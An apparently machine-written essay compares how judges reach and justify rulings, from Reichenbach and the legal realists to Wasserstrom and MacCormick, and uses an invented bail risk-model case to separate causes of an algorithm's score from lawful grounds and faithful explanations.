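# How judges reach decisions and how they justify them, as a model for explaining AI decisions

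## What a judge decides and what a judge writes

In most legal systems, a judge who decides a case also gives reasons for the decision, often in writing. Those reasons may not match how the judge reached it. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for about a century over how wide the gap is and whether it matters. The argument has recently become relevant to AI as well. Courts, lenders and public agencies use algorithms to score people, and people harmed by a score want to know why, much as the losing side in a lawsuit does. Judges have long experience answering that question, so their practice is an obvious model for explaining an algorithm's output. Whether it is a good model depends on how much a judge's stated reasons reveal about the decision.

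### One refusal and three questions

In an invented case, a man charged with burglary asks for bail, that is, release until his trial. The judge refuses and cites two missed court dates. The court also has a risk model, a program that turns facts about a defendant into a number between 0 and 1 and recommends refusal above 0.50. The man's score is 0.62, so the model also recommends refusal. A technician then reruns the program, changing one input at a time. Without the missed dates, the score is 0.58, which is still a refusal. With the dates restored and a different postcode, it is 0.44, which is a release. Under the law of this imaginary place, a judge may refuse bail to someone who is unlikely to come back for trial, and missed dates count as evidence of this but a home address does not.

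For the model, we can calculate what caused the decision. The score cleared the threshold by 0.12. Swapping the postcode lowers the score by 0.18, which is enough to bring it under the threshold, while deleting the missed dates lowers it by only 0.04. The postcode was therefore an *operative reason*, a consideration that moved the decision-maker, so that changing it could have changed the decision. (For a program, "moved" only means that the input shifted the output.) The missed dates could still decide another case. If they account for the same 0.04 of another defendant's score of 0.52, they keep him in jail.

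A decision-maker's beliefs about its own reasons are a separate matter. If a colleague asked the judge about her decision, she would presumably mention the missed dates and mean it. *Sincerity* is the match between the reasons a decision-maker states and those it believes moved it, so a sincere judge can still be wrong about what moved her. The program has no beliefs about why it produced 0.62, and any explanation beside the score comes from a person or another piece of software.

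Whether the stated reason justifies the result depends on the law and the evidence, not on what happened inside the decider. Under the law of the invented case, two missed court dates are a proper ground for refusing bail, even if the man's postcode alone led the model to refuse it. In that case, a clerk who prints "two missed court dates" under the model's refusal gives a true fact and a lawful ground, but misleads the man about what would have had to be different for him to go home. The printed line is a *rationalization*, a reason offered for a decision that it did not produce, though the clerk may have acted in good faith.

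Nobody can rerun the judge's decision with one fact changed to see what tipped it. The missed dates may have tipped her decision even though they did not tip the model's, in which case the same sentence is accurate as an explanation of her ruling and inaccurate as an explanation of the score. The address may also have influenced her without her noticing. Lawyers would call that an *extralegal factor*, an influence on a ruling that the law tells the judge to ignore or does not recognize. Even if we could rerun her decision, changing one fact at a time could miss what mattered, a problem that the bail numbers happen to avoid. If she would have refused bail on the missed dates alone, and also on the seriousness of the charge alone, then removing either one would change nothing, and neither would seem to matter. We would have to remove both together to find what moved her.

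### Where the distinction comes from

The standard vocabulary for separating these questions comes from the philosophy of science. In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) observed that real thinking drifts and skips steps, even among scientists of genius. He argued that a theory of knowledge that tracked all of this could not also be logically complete. He therefore left actual thinking to psychology and assigned philosophy the "rational reconstruction", a series of defensible steps from starting point to conclusion that replaces the steps the thinker really took. His example was the difference between how a mathematician finds a theorem and how the same mathematician presents it in public. He held that a reconstruction could be acceptable even if nobody had actually thought that way.

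His names for the two sides are still used. The *context of discovery* is the psychological or computational process that actually produced a result, such as a theory or a ruling. The *context of justification* is the assessment of whether good reasons support the result, however it came about.

Karl Popper had made a similar distinction in German in 1934, and the two men corresponded about it. The English version, *The Problem of Induction* (Popper, 1959), separates questions of fact from questions of validity. How a new idea occurs to a person may interest psychologists, but Popper called it "irrelevant to the logical analysis of scientific knowledge". Logic starts once somebody has put the idea into words. One can then ask whether it contradicts itself or other accepted statements, deduce predictions from it, and compare those with experiment. Popper did not want philosophers to reconstruct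 how a person arrived at an idea at all. He thought every discovery had an irrational element, and only the later tests were open to logic.

August Kekulé's ring structure for benzene is a good example. At a celebration in Berlin in 1890, Kekulé said that he had once dozed by the fire and seen chains of atoms twisting like snakes, until one seized its own tail. Rocke, in *It Began with a Daydream*, places the episode in early 1862, if it happened as described. The evidence was then against a ring, because chemists believed they had found two forms of benzene and the ring theory allows only one. Research in 1863 and 1864 showed that this was a mistake, and the pattern that the ring theory predicts began to appear: one form of benzene, one form when a single hydrogen atom is replaced, and three forms when two are. Kekulé's first paper on the structure, in 1865, argued from the chemistry and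 did not mention the dream. Thinking up a structure was the easy part, since by Rocke's account one could draw more than 200 that fit benzene's formula. Kekulé was the first to build a serious empirical case for any one of them.

The three bail questions apply here almost unchanged. The idea may have come from the daydream or, as Rocke allows, from an earlier chemist's ring-like drawing that Kekulé had seen and half forgotten. Kekulé believed it came from the daydream, though some scholars have accused him of inventing the story. Rocke thinks he was sincere, but adds that a sincere man can misremember and that nobody can document a private mental event. The case for the ring rests on the counts of isomers (the distinct forms of a compound) and would hold even if the daydream story were proved false. Kekulé seems to have seen this himself. Hafner (1979), in *August Kekulé*, quotes his advice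 to learn to dream, but to examine the dreams critically before publishing them.

### How philosophers attacked it

For several decades most philosophers of science left the study of discovery to other fields. Norwood Russell Hanson objected in the late 1950s, and Lynch and Coulter report that he blamed the neglect on the distinction between discovery and justification. Hanson claimed that there is a logic to arriving at a hypothesis. A scientist meets something surprising, sees that it would be unsurprising if a certain kind of hypothesis were true, and so has good reason to work on hypotheses of that kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, the scheme did not hold up very well. It lets through too many hypotheses, and historians no longer accept Hanson's main example, his account of how Kepler arrived at the elliptical orbit of Mars.

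Other objections to separating discovery from justification were stronger. Herbert Simon and his colleagues treated discovery as a search guided by rules of thumb and wrote programs that carried it out. One of them, BACON, recovered Kepler's third law of planetary motion from data that people supplied. It designed no experiments, but a process is hard to call irrational when a program can carry out part of it. Thomas Kuhn challenged the idea that discovery is an event. Carl Scheele and Joseph Priestley each isolated the gas now known as oxygen, but neither understood what it was. Antoine Lavoisier explained its role in burning in 1777 but misdescribed the gas itself. Chemists discovered oxygen between 1774 and 1777, but no single moment in those years counts as the discovery, so there is no clear point at which discovery ends and justification begins.

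A weaker version of the distinction survived these challenges. Paul Hoyningen-Huene proposed that the two contexts are two questions one can ask about any claim at any time: how someone came to accept it, and whether good reasons support it. Kuhn's history and Simon's programs don't undermine this version, which is the one that matters most for courts.

This may not be what Reichenbach meant, though. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, argues that his reconstruction largely describes the scientist's own argument, including any logical mistakes, and that evaluating the argument is a further task. Reichenbach also wrote that a reconstruction is not arbitrary and must correspond to actual thinking. A judgment made up entirely of sound reasons the judge never considered would satisfy Hoyningen-Huene's second question, but Reichenbach probably would not have accepted it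 as a reconstruction.

Legal theorists took up the distinction because it seemed to fit a quarrel they already had. Richard Wasserstrom used it to argue that the legal realists, who said that judges start from a hunch, and their formalist opponents were studying different things. Golding (1984), in *Discovery and Justification in Science and Law*, applied both the distinction and the criticisms of it to the realists' account of judging. Silveira (2014), in *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions*, argues that the two labels are too coarse, because a judge has to persuade herself before she persuades anyone else, with reasons that may make sense only to her. Silveira counts this private justification as part of discovery and separates it from the arguments the judge later offers the public. The second question in the bail case is about this private justification, which a simple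 division into discovery and justification tends to obscure.

### What a reasoned judgment contains

A court's *published reasons* are the reasons it states for its decision. A conventional judgment has four ingredients: the facts as the judge finds them, the legal rule, the application of the rule to the facts, and an answer to what each side argued. In the invented bail case, the judge might find that the man missed two hearings. She would state the rule that a court may refuse bail to someone unlikely to return for trial, and say that the missed hearings make his return unlikely. If his lawyer has submitted a hospital letter for one of the two dates, she also has to address the letter, perhaps by saying that it explains one absence but not the other. If she didn't mention the letter, her ruling might still be correct, but the man would have no sign that she had read it.

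Judgments vary in order and length. *The Appellate Judgment* describes how judges in the English Court of Appeal begin with the law and then go closely through facts that the trial judge has usually already found. English judges have recently been advised to write less. Deka Chambers' *The Dekagram* (2025) reports Lord Justice Males' recommendation that a judge should identify the issues, refer to the relevant evidence and give the core reasons. Judges can often leave out background facts and undisputed law.

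The first reader of a judgment is the side that lost. 33 Bedford Row's *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)* quotes the courts' explanation that without reasons, the losing party cannot tell whether the judge made a mistake and so whether an appeal is worth bringing. The next reader is the appeal court. In an adoption case on The National Archives website, the appeal judges had to decide whether an eight-page judgment explained clearly enough the factors considered and the reasoning behind the order. Later courts and lawyers also read judgments to find the rule and how widely it applies, and they may care very little about who won.

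None of these readers gets a full account of the judge's thinking, and English law does not require one. The leading decision is *English v Emery Reimbold & Strick* (2002). Under its standard, as summarised in *Judge's Reasons Must Show How Reached*, the judge need not identify every factor that weighed in appraising the evidence but must record the matters critical to the decision. Fenwick Elliott's *Halifax Life Limited v Equitable Life Assurance Society* quotes a similar formula, under which reasons must show the conclusions reached on the "principal important controversial issues".

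The way courts word these tests can obscure what appeal judges assess. A ruling on the site of The National Archives quotes Lord Justice Thorpe, who asked whether a judgment explains the findings, the conclusions and "the process of reasoning by which he has arrived at" them. Read literally, that is a question about discovery, or how the judge reached the decision. But on an ordinary appeal, the judges normally have only the text and the record of the case, so they assess the reasoning on the page. They can check that the man missed the hearings, that missed hearings count in law, and that the judge dealt with the hospital letter, but they can't check that the missed hearings are what led her to her decision.

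### Explaining an algorithm

Discussions of algorithms use a related pair of terms. A *faithful explanation* correctly reports what produced a system's output. A *post-hoc explanation* is one that a person or another program constructs after the output exists. "Post-hoc" refers only to timing, though people often take it to mean "made up". The technician's finding that another postcode would have given 0.44 is post-hoc because it came after the refusal, and faithful because it is true of the program. It is also a *counterfactual explanation*, which names a change of input that would have changed the result.

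Faithfulness also depends on what the explanation claims. "The missed dates raised the score" is faithful, since they added 0.04. Most readers would take "Refused because of two missed dates" to mean that the man would have got bail without them, and on that reading it is not faithful.

When the model is a short formula, developers have little explanation to construct, because anyone with the weights can redo the sum. A large neural network may contain billions of numbers, and usually no single one of them stands for missed court dates, so developers explain it indirectly. They alter inputs and watch the output, as the technician did, or they fit a small readable model that imitates the large one around the case in question and explain the imitation. The imitation can agree with the original on every nearby case and still compute its output differently. Language models, the systems behind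 chatbots, can also write a *chain of thought*, intermediate text that comes before the answer. Although this text is not post-hoc and looks very much like a record of the process, it may be unfaithful, because the answer can depend on something left out of the text.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation covers only what caused the decision. In the invented case, the man's postcode tipped the score, but it is not a lawful ground for keeping him in jail. His two missed court dates are a lawful ground, but citing them does not explain what tipped the score. His lawyer can use the postcode to attack the model, and she can produce the hospital letter in response to the missed dates.

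## The realist charge that judges decide first and find reasons afterwards

*Legal realism* was a movement, strongest in the United States in the 1920s and 1930s, whose members held that legal rules alone do not explain rulings. They are best known for the charge that judges choose a result first and then look for law to support it. Some of the evidence came from judges, including Hutcheson (1929), who drew on eleven years as a federal trial judge in Texas in *The Judgment Intuitive* and said that he decided hard cases by hunch.

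He settled easy cases more or less by rule of thumb. In a difficult one, he went through all the evidence and argument and thought it over before waiting for a feeling about which side should win, so he was not describing a guess. Collisions at sea were a good example, because each crew swears to its own ship's version. He would replay the accident in his mind, with everyone where the testimony put them, until he had a hunch about how to rearrange them. Then he checked whether the new story worked.

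The written opinion came later, and Hutcheson called it an "apologia". In one patent case, the lawyers disagreed about whether a device was a real invention or a routine mechanical improvement. He waited, felt that it was an invention, and ruled that the other side had infringed the patent. By his own account, he then used so much legal language in the ruling that both lawyers accepted it, one because he trusted the hunch and the other because he liked the terminology. Hutcheson wrote that a judge must find a legal category that at least seems to support the result, because he must not look arbitrary. He thought judges ought to decide hard cases this way.

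Dewey (1924), in *Logical Method and Law*, had already offered a general account of why people think in this order. They start with a confused situation and a vague idea of a possible conclusion, then look for principles and facts that would support it or help them choose between rival conclusions. The textbook syllogism (all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal) shows the result of thinking but not how someone reached it. The Athenians who tried Socrates already knew he was mortal. They had to decide whether he should die at a particular time and in a particular way, and no general premise settles that. Courts still have to explain their decisions, and Dewey held that explaining a decision follows a different logic from searching for one. Reichenbach made a similar distinction between discovery and justification in 1938.

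The lawyer Jerome Frank, who later became a judge, extended Hutcheson's account of his own thinking to the whole profession. Psychologists reported that people usually begin with a conclusion and then look for premises, and Frank (1930), in *Law and the Modern Mind*, saw no reason why judges should be different. He also quoted a letter by James Kent, a celebrated American judge of a century earlier. Kent wrote that he mastered the facts, saw where justice lay, and only then searched the authorities, where he almost always found principles to suit his view. This is thin evidence for a claim about all judges, because it comes from a few men describing their own minds, and a sincere person can be wrong about that, as Kekulé may have been about his daydream.

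### Three claims in one

The charge combines three claims. The psychological claim is that judges reach a conclusion before they find the argument for it. The logical claim is that the available rules permit more than one result. The causal claim is that something other than the rules explains the result. Writers often fail to separate these claims. Tumonis (2012), in *Legal Realism & Judicial Decision-Making*, for instance, combines the psychological and causal claims when he credits the realists with the thesis that judges prefer an outcome, usually on non-legal grounds, before they turn to the rules.

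The psychological claim can be true when the other two are false. Suppose a stricter law in the invented bail case required the court to refuse bail to anyone who had missed two hearings without an excuse. An experienced judge glances at the file and knows that the man will stay in jail before she recalls the rule. Her conclusion came first, but the rule allows no other result. The rule is also the most likely cause of her hunch, since she has applied it for years.

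Frank accepted that rules can work like this. He called the influences behind a judge's hunches "hunch-producers" and counted legal rules among them. He also thought that people who cannot find acceptable premises for a conclusion will drop it and try another, unless they are arbitrary or mad. On this account, rules can both suggest a result and lead the judge to reject one, even if she never reasons from rule to result in the order her opinion presents.

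The logical claim therefore needs its own evidence. Frank's best example is a study by a Professor Tulin of drunk drivers who ran people over. Courts in some American states held that such a driver could be guilty of assault with intent to kill only if he actually meant to kill, while courts in other states held that reckless disregard for life was enough. Tulin compared the states' penalties and found that Georgia's penalty for reckless driving was far lighter than Iowa's. By stretching "intent", Georgia's courts could punish a drunk driver about as severely as Iowa's courts could for reckless driving alone. Both readings of "intent" were open to a court, and on Tulin's account the wish for an adequate sentence explains which one each court chose, so the example supports the causal claim as well as the logical one. Tulin's explanation does not require a hunch, because a Georgia judge could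 have compared the penalties slowly and deliberately before deciding.

Scholars disagree about how much the rules leave open. The realists showed that accepted methods of legal argument often produce equally good cases for opposite results. Etchemendy, in *Legal Realism and Legal Reality*, argues that this proves less than most lawyers think. In his view, the realists showed that lawyers with ordinary ability, training and resources cannot find the answer to many legal questions, but a right answer may still exist. He adds that this weaker conclusion was enough for the realists' practical aims. That seems right, because a correct answer does little for a defendant if nobody in the courtroom can identify it.

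Frank supported the causal claim with a survey of thousands of minor cases in the New York City magistrates' courts from 1914 to 1916. One magistrate heard 546 people charged with intoxication and discharged one of them. Another heard 673 and found 531 not guilty. In vagrancy cases, the share discharged ran from 4.5% to 79%, depending on the magistrate. The survey compared types of charge rather than matched defendants, so some of the gap may reflect differences in who came before each magistrate. But defendants charged with intoxication are unlikely to have differed that much between courtrooms, and later researchers ran experiments that gave different judges the same case. The figures also don't show whether the magistrates had hunches, because a magistrate who applied a strict theory of drunkenness step by step would produce the same numbers as one who simply disliked drunks.

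### Personality or pattern

The realists disagreed about what explains rulings besides the rules. Frank stressed the individual judge's personality, especially its effect on how the judge hears evidence. A witness's cough or twang may stir a pleasant or painful memory and change how much of the testimony the judge believes or even remembers. Frank thought such private reactions often mattered more than a judge's politics or class. He quoted a Chicago prosecutor who went through a list of 28 judges with a defence lawyer to agree on one for a series of trials. The defence lawyer turned down one judge because the judge might sneer at the witnesses, which would not appear in the record.

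Karl Llewellyn, the law professor from whom Frank borrowed the name "legal realism", expected to find more order than Frank did. In a preface written eighteen years after the book, Frank called Llewellyn a "rule skeptic" and himself a "fact skeptic". Rule skeptics distrusted the "paper rules" that courts state in their opinions, but they believed there were also "real rules", regularities in what courts do that lawyers could use to predict rulings. Tulin's drunk-driving cases fit Llewellyn's view better than Frank's. Courts in different states disagreed about doctrine but gave similar punishments for similar conduct, and this pattern is visible without knowing anything about a particular judge.

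Herman Oliphant, who published on precedent in 1928, also sought to explain decisions by judges' responses to the facts, and he gave the rules an even smaller role. Llewellyn, as quoted in *Legal Realism and ‘Working’ Rules* (2022), thought Oliphant came close to saying that in some cases the orthodox rules hardly influence how judges react to the facts. Llewellyn said he could not understand such a position. He believed that at least some of the rules in the books guide judges and narrow the range of possible decisions.

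In the philosopher Brian Leiter's reading, the realists split into a sociological wing, which looked to influences that judges share, and a psychological wing, which looked to each judge's quirks. The difference matters for the causal claim because shared influences produce patterns across a whole court, while private quirks should not. The realist Felix Cohen noted in 1935 that courts behave with a good deal of predictable uniformity, which is a difficulty for the psychological wing. *Legal Realism and ‘Working’ Rules* presents this as an unresolved tension in the movement. The tension eases somewhat if each judge's quirks are stable. Anyone who knew which New York magistrate was sitting could have forecast the drunkenness cases fairly well, even though the court as a whole looked erratic.

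Frank later narrowed his position on prediction. John Dickinson, a critic of the realists, had argued that a lawyer who knows the rule for a type of case can often predict the result without studying the judge's psychology. In *Are Judges Human?*, Frank (1931) answered that students who believed this would be baffled by real courts. Lucy (2023), in *Algorithms and adjudication*, summarises the second part of the essay as claiming that the outcomes of lawsuits are almost impossible to predict. In the later preface, Frank granted that good lawyers guess right most of the time when nobody disputes the facts. By then he mainly doubted predictions about trials with conflicting witnesses. A judge who believes the wrong witness can apply the right rule correctly and still jail the wrong person, and the appeal court will seldom notice because it sees only a transcript.

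People often sum up realism, and Frank in particular, with the slogan that law is what the judge had for breakfast. Some defenders of the realists say that none of them ever entertained the idea, but Priel (2020), in *Law Is What the Judge Had for Breakfast*, found references to it in both Frank and Llewellyn, as well as in many sources from long before the movement began. The idea may not always have been a joke, since many people in the nineteenth century believed that health depended on digestion. Roscoe Pound, later one of Frank's main targets, used a version in 1905 to mock the *cadi*, a judge in an Islamic court, as dispensing justice according to "the state of his digestion". Frank quoted Pound's line in 1931 to reject it, pointing out that cadis are supposed to apply a body of religious law. The slogan is a poor summary of Frank's theory, in which rules are among the causes of a ruling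 and the other influences come from the judge's whole life.

### What the formalists believed

The realists' opponents, whom later writers call *formalists*, supposedly saw a judge as a machine that takes in rules and facts and puts out rulings. According to Tumonis, the historian Brian Tamanaha argues that few American lawyers ever believed this. Tamanaha says every account of the formalists' "mechanical jurisprudence" came from a realist, and Pound and Frank took much of their description from German writers discussing their own legal system.

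William Hammond does not fit the realists' version well. Frank quotes him as a typical believer in an invisible law that scholars infer from decided cases, much as an astronomer infers a planet's orbit. But in 1881, as Tumonis shows, Hammond wrote that even the most honest judge knows the authorities cited in his opinions often had little to do with the decision, and that the court may have looked them up afterwards. Francis Lieber wrote in 1839 that in finely balanced cases, much depends on an instinctive feeling that comes from long experience. Both men published these views decades before Hutcheson admitted to relying on hunches.

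The realists had real opponents. Etchemendy breaks the orthodox view into four beliefs: judges find law rather than make it, the law has an answer to every question, lawyers can work those answers out, and they can do so with legal methods alone. He traces the first two to Joseph Beale and the last two to Christopher Columbus Langdell, both influential Harvard professors. All four beliefs are about the law and how to study it, not about how judges think. Hammond could consistently hold that the law has a right answer and that judges usually feel their way towards it. So the threat to the formalists comes from the realists' logical claim, while the psychological claim that made the realists notorious does little damage.

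Formalism still has defenders. Sachs (2019), in *Finding Law*, argues that judges can find unwritten law, just as people recognise and follow social norms that nobody deliberately made. Even Dewey agreed with the formalists' main practical point, that people need to know in advance how courts will treat their contracts and conduct. He thought rules should be as definite as possible, but that rigid rules give a false sense of security once business and technology have changed.

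### What the realists wanted done

Hutcheson asked for the smallest change. He thought good judges need intuition, so he wanted law schools to study and develop it alongside legal logic. Llewellyn and the other rule skeptics wanted better predictions of court decisions, so that clients could learn where they stood before they acted. Dewey wanted judges to treat legal rules as working hypotheses and revise them when they worked badly in practice. He still wanted judges to give reasoned opinions. Without a rational statement of the grounds, he wrote, the parties have only the judge's authority to go on, and later courts have no rule for similar cases. But he worried that judges would replace the thinking that had led them to the result with rigid formulas that only looked rigorous.

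Frank's remedy bears most directly on what a decision-maker should disclose. *"Discovery" in Judicial Decision-Making* (Anderson, 1992) quotes Frank's hope that bigots and tyrants on the bench would be exposed if every opinion set out "all the actual grounds of the decision". He imagined judges adding notes to their opinions that described the personal experiences that had swayed them. He expected this to change the decisions too, because a judge who knew her prejudices could guard against them.

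The New York survey had already tested a modest version of this idea. It compared magistrates' figures in the hope that those who saw their own beside their colleagues' would correct their peculiarities, but the results were so disconcerting that the comparisons stopped. Frank's proposal also has a problem of its own, because a judge who has never noticed her dislike of a certain kind of witness would leave it out of her notes in good faith. Frank believed that the most important influences on a judge are the most obscure, and that only the judge, or a psychologist working closely with her, could uncover them.

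## The reply that a justification stands however the decision was reached

Frank wanted judges to disclose the personal history behind their rulings. The most direct reply is that nobody needs this history to tell a good ruling from a bad one, as the lawyer and philosopher Richard Wasserstrom argued in *The Judicial Decision* (1961). In an example that Anderson quotes, a scientist announces a vaccine against cancer and explains that he found the formula by writing 1,000 chemical combinations on slips of paper and drawing one from a hat. The method is absurd, but the vaccine may still work, and a trial will show whether it does.

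Wasserstrom thought a hunch, like the hat, was a way of reaching a conclusion and not a way of justifying it. He thought Frank and Hutcheson were probably right about how judges arrive at a ruling, but that their formalist opponents were describing how a judge shows that the ruling is justified. He read published opinions as reports of that second procedure. On that reading, an opinion that leaves out the hunch is no more dishonest than a journal article that leaves out the hat.

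### The argument in five steps

1. How a judge came to a ruling is one question, and whether good reasons support it is another.
2. Good reasons support a ruling if it follows from a legal rule and the facts of the case, and if the court can also defend its choice of that rule.
3. Other people can check both conditions from the law, the evidence and the opinion, without knowing anything about the judge's mind.
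4. A ruling that began as a hunch, or even as a prejudice, can therefore be justified.
5. The realists can be right about how judges think while the formalists are right about what a ruling needs.

A hunch doesn't make a ruling right, and Wasserstrom insisted that judges must be able to justify a decision before they announce it. How many bad rulings this requirement prevents depends on how demanding the test in step 2 is.

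Wasserstrom's own test has two levels. According to Allen's (1962) review of the book, the court must deduce the ruling from a legal rule and show that the rule is desirable, which for Wasserstrom meant that it promotes the most happiness with the least conflict. Suppose a man has promised to look after a friend's gun and return it on request, and the friend, who has been talking about suicide, asks for it back. "Always keep your promises" is a useful rule, and it requires him to hand over the gun. Wasserstrom answered that a careful person would prefer a better rule, with an exception for promises that would very probably cause an immediate death if kept. Allen found it alarming that the right result depended on so much care. The example is also weak because nearly everyone knows the man should keep the gun before drafting the exception. They choose the rule to fit their view of the case,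 and someone with a worse view could draft an exception to fit that.

Neil MacCormick developed the reply further in *Legal Reasoning and Legal Theory* (1978). He kept Wasserstrom's distinction and began with deduction from a valid rule and the proven facts, but accepted the realists' point that deduction may support both sides. A case that Silveira takes from Anderson's later book is an example. A woman was opening the boot of her parked car when another car hit the car beside hers and pushed it into her. One insurer had to pay if she counted as an "occupant" of her car, and a different insurer if she did not. Either result could be written as a syllogism, because the dispute was entirely about the meaning of "occupant".

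MacCormick added tests for choosing between rival readings in such cases. The court must be willing to apply its reading to every similar case. The reading must not contradict any binding rule and must fit the wider principles of the law. The court also compares the consequences of each reading, weighing justice, common sense, public benefit and convenience. The arbiter in the insurance case did some of this work. He compared "occupant" with the insurers' agreement on pedestrians, looked the word up in a dictionary, and read earlier cases and the laws of other Canadian provinces before he decided she was not an occupant.

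H. L. A. Hart, the English legal philosopher, granted in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a judge might decide by hunch and then pick a rule from a catalogue, pretending that it required the result. But he thought that in most intuitive decisions the judge was already disposed to follow the rule she cites, and other lawyers would agree that it was relevant, just as a chess player who moves at a glance is still playing by the rules. Hart's version requires more than Wasserstrom's, since a judge's disposition to follow a rule is a fact about her, and readers can't verify it from one opinion. They would need to see over many cases whether she also follows the rule when it goes against her hunch.

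### Whether courts test rulings as scientists test theories

The hat is harmless because it has no influence on the trial. Golding asked whether the parallel with science holds for judges.

Anderson checked the parallel between science and law in more detail, using MacCormick's version, and found that it failed at almost every point. Rival scientific theories face the same experimental results, which support one and count against the other. Rival rulings each have their own consequences, and one may do better on public benefit while the other does better on justice, so the judge still has to choose after testing them. Another laboratory can repeat an experiment, but another judge can only weigh the case again with different knowledge and values. Deduction also has a different purpose in each field, because scientists deduce predictions to find out whether a theory is false, while a court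 that deduces a result from a rule has already accepted the rule.

These differences weaken step 3. A judge who dislikes the defendant's neighbourhood may have a hunch against him and then, for the same reason, find the arguments for refusing bail more persuasive. It is as if the slip drawn from the hat could affect who fell ill in the trial. Wasserstrom could answer that appeal judges test the justification separately. To some extent they do, because they can catch a misread statute or evidence the judge ignored, but they are less useful against a prejudice they share.

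### How the search shapes the ruling

Anderson mainly complains that legal theorists dismissed discovery as irrational and stopped studying it. Frank had described judges doing five things: puzzling over the case, having a hunch, checking it, reaching a decision and setting the decision out. Wasserstrom counted the checking as justification and treated the realists' account as covering only the puzzling and the hunch, which made it easier to reconcile the realists with their opponents. If Frank was right, judges test their hunches against rules while they are still deciding.

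The standards for a good justification can also guide the search for a decision, as Wasserstrom himself granted. A judge who knows that her ruling must fit existing law will look for ideas in similar cases. In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co.* (1916), a New York court had to decide whether a car maker was liable to an owner injured by a defective wheel. Earlier cases had dealt with loaded guns and poison, and the court reasoned that a carelessly made car, like them, was reasonably certain to endanger life. Anderson treats the comparison as a way of finding the solution as well as defending it. But his evidence is the court's published reasoning, which may show only how the judges chose to present the comparison. Ralli, who has surveyed theories of judicial intuition, also sees nothing mysterious in how judges find solutions, and treats intuition as the skill of recognizing where to keep working.

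None of this refutes the reply. Even when a judge searches and tests at the same time, her readers can still ask separately how she reached her ruling and whether her reasons justify it. But the search matters in another way, because an opinion defends the ruling only against alternatives that the judge or the lawyers thought of. Suppose the judge in the invented bail case could have released the man on condition that he report daily to the police, but nobody in the courtroom thought of this. Her reasons for refusing bail may be true, lawful and well argued, but he is in jail because nobody considered that option.

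### When sound reasons support either result

Step 2 tests whether good reasons support a ruling, but not whether equally good reasons support the opposite one. If they do, the published reasons can't explain why the man lost, because a judge with the same law and evidence could have given equally good reasons for releasing him. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes made the logical point in 1897: "You can give any conclusion a logical form."

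Allen made a similar objection to Wasserstrom. When the real choice is between competing values, he wrote, an emphasis on deduction is often "little more than dust for the eyes of the unwary". According to Allen, a judge has discretion in deciding which events to treat as having happened, how to describe them in legal terms, which rule to pick and how to interpret it. A valid deduction from the chosen rule and description can't show that either choice was right. Wasserstrom acknowledged the problem. A short notice of *The Judicial Decision* (1961) in the *Review of Metaphysics* quotes his admission that his procedure came at the "price of becoming imprecise at certain crucial points".

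He and MacCormick could reply that they set out to say when a ruling is acceptable, and that explaining why a judge chose it is a job for psychologists. If the law permits both refusal and release, the man has no legal complaint about being refused. This reply is consistent, and it may be all that an appeal court needs. But the man can reasonably ask why he was refused, and the fact that the law allowed refusal doesn't explain this, because the law also allowed his release.

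Defenders of legal argument can also argue that good reasons are available on both sides less often than the realists believed. Wellman (1985), in *Practical Reasoning and Judicial Justification*, points out that lawyers dispute arguments they disagree about, which would make little sense unless they assumed common standards. He compares these standards to grammar, which speakers use to reject bad sentences whether or not they can state the rules. The comparison is a good one, but it also supports the objection, because grammar rules out many sentences and still leaves the speaker to choose what to say. Standards of legal argument may likewise rule out most arguments in a case and leave a good one on each side. Wellman himself rejects Ronald Dworkin's view that every legal dispute must have a right answer.

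MacCormick's demand that a ruling cover all similar cases is more useful here. A judge who refuses bail, citing two missed court dates, must also refuse it to the next defendant with the same record or point to a relevant difference. She may have been free to decide the first case either way, but that decision limits her later ones. Outsiders can check whether she is consistent by comparing her cases, though they still won't know why she decided the first one as she did.

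A published reason can also help to explain a decision without being the motive for it. Silveira imagines a man, John, whose wife invites him to a party. He feels lazy and wants to stay at home, so he tells her they should save the cost of a babysitter. His motive was laziness, but he might have gone if he had not found a respectable excuse. Legal reasons may influence Frank's judges in the same way, because they drop a hunch they can't support.

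### Minds as black boxes

Brożek, Furman, Jakubiec and Kucharzyk (2023) apply this reply to AI. Critics of automated decisions often complain that the program is a "black box", meaning nobody can see how it reached its answer. Brożek and colleagues think this complaint mixes up four problems, which they call opacity, strangeness, unpredictability and justification.

Brożek and colleagues think opacity is less of a problem than people suppose. They imagine a program that recommends sentences for repeat offenders by searching a huge database of earlier ones. Its designers know that it looks for patterns, but may not know which pattern led to a particular sentence. Brożek and colleagues argue that we know even less about a human judge, because psychologists have only a tentative outline of how the mind finds patterns. They think people are more bothered by how strange programs are. People explain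 one another's conduct by beliefs and desires, and they do it so automatically that other minds seem transparent. Programs don't fit this scheme, and Brożek and colleagues doubt that people will get used to them as they got used to cars.

People also dislike surprises. Nobody would question a program that always added numbers up to 100 correctly, even if it was needlessly complicated. But people turn to machine learning in law and medicine because it can find things they would have missed, so some of its answers will be unexpected.

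That leaves justification. The paper argues that the difficulty here comes from assuming that a decision is rational only if conscious reasoning came before it, and that people should drop this assumption. A program's output fails that test, but so would most human decisions if, as the paper holds, they come from unconscious processes and argument mainly follows afterwards. That is a strong reading of the psychological research. If a decision is rational whenever someone can defend it afterwards, a program's decisions can qualify too. The paper concludes that the law need not demand more explanation of a program than of a person, at least where the program performs no worse, but that the people affected should still get a simplified description of how it works.

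The comparison with human minds leaves out that a technician can often rerun a program with one input changed. Nobody can do this with a judge, but that is a poor reason not to do it with the program.

### A bail case in two modules

The system that Brożek and colleagues propose reaches a decision first and then justifies it, the order that the realists described. An *intuitive module* uses machine learning on past cases to propose a decision. A *rational module* then uses formal logic to work backwards from the decision, searching for rules and facts that support it. They compare this to analysis in Greek geometry, where one assumes the result and reasons back to something already known. The logic might be *defeasible*, meaning that a conclusion holds only until a further fact or rule defeats it.

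If the search for a justification fails, a feedback loop either rejects the decision and has the intuitive module generate another, or changes the decision and tests it again. An ordinary post-hoc explanation has no such loop, so it doesn't change the output.

The intuitive module gives the man with two missed court dates a score of 0.62 and proposes refusing bail. The rational module starts from that conclusion and looks for a rule that supports it. It finds that a court may refuse bail to someone unlikely to return, that missed court dates are evidence of this, and that the man's file contains two. The argument is complete, so the system refuses bail and cites the missed dates without mentioning the postcode. This is the same misleading explanation the clerk gave, except that a module has now checked that the missed dates are a lawful ground for refusal.

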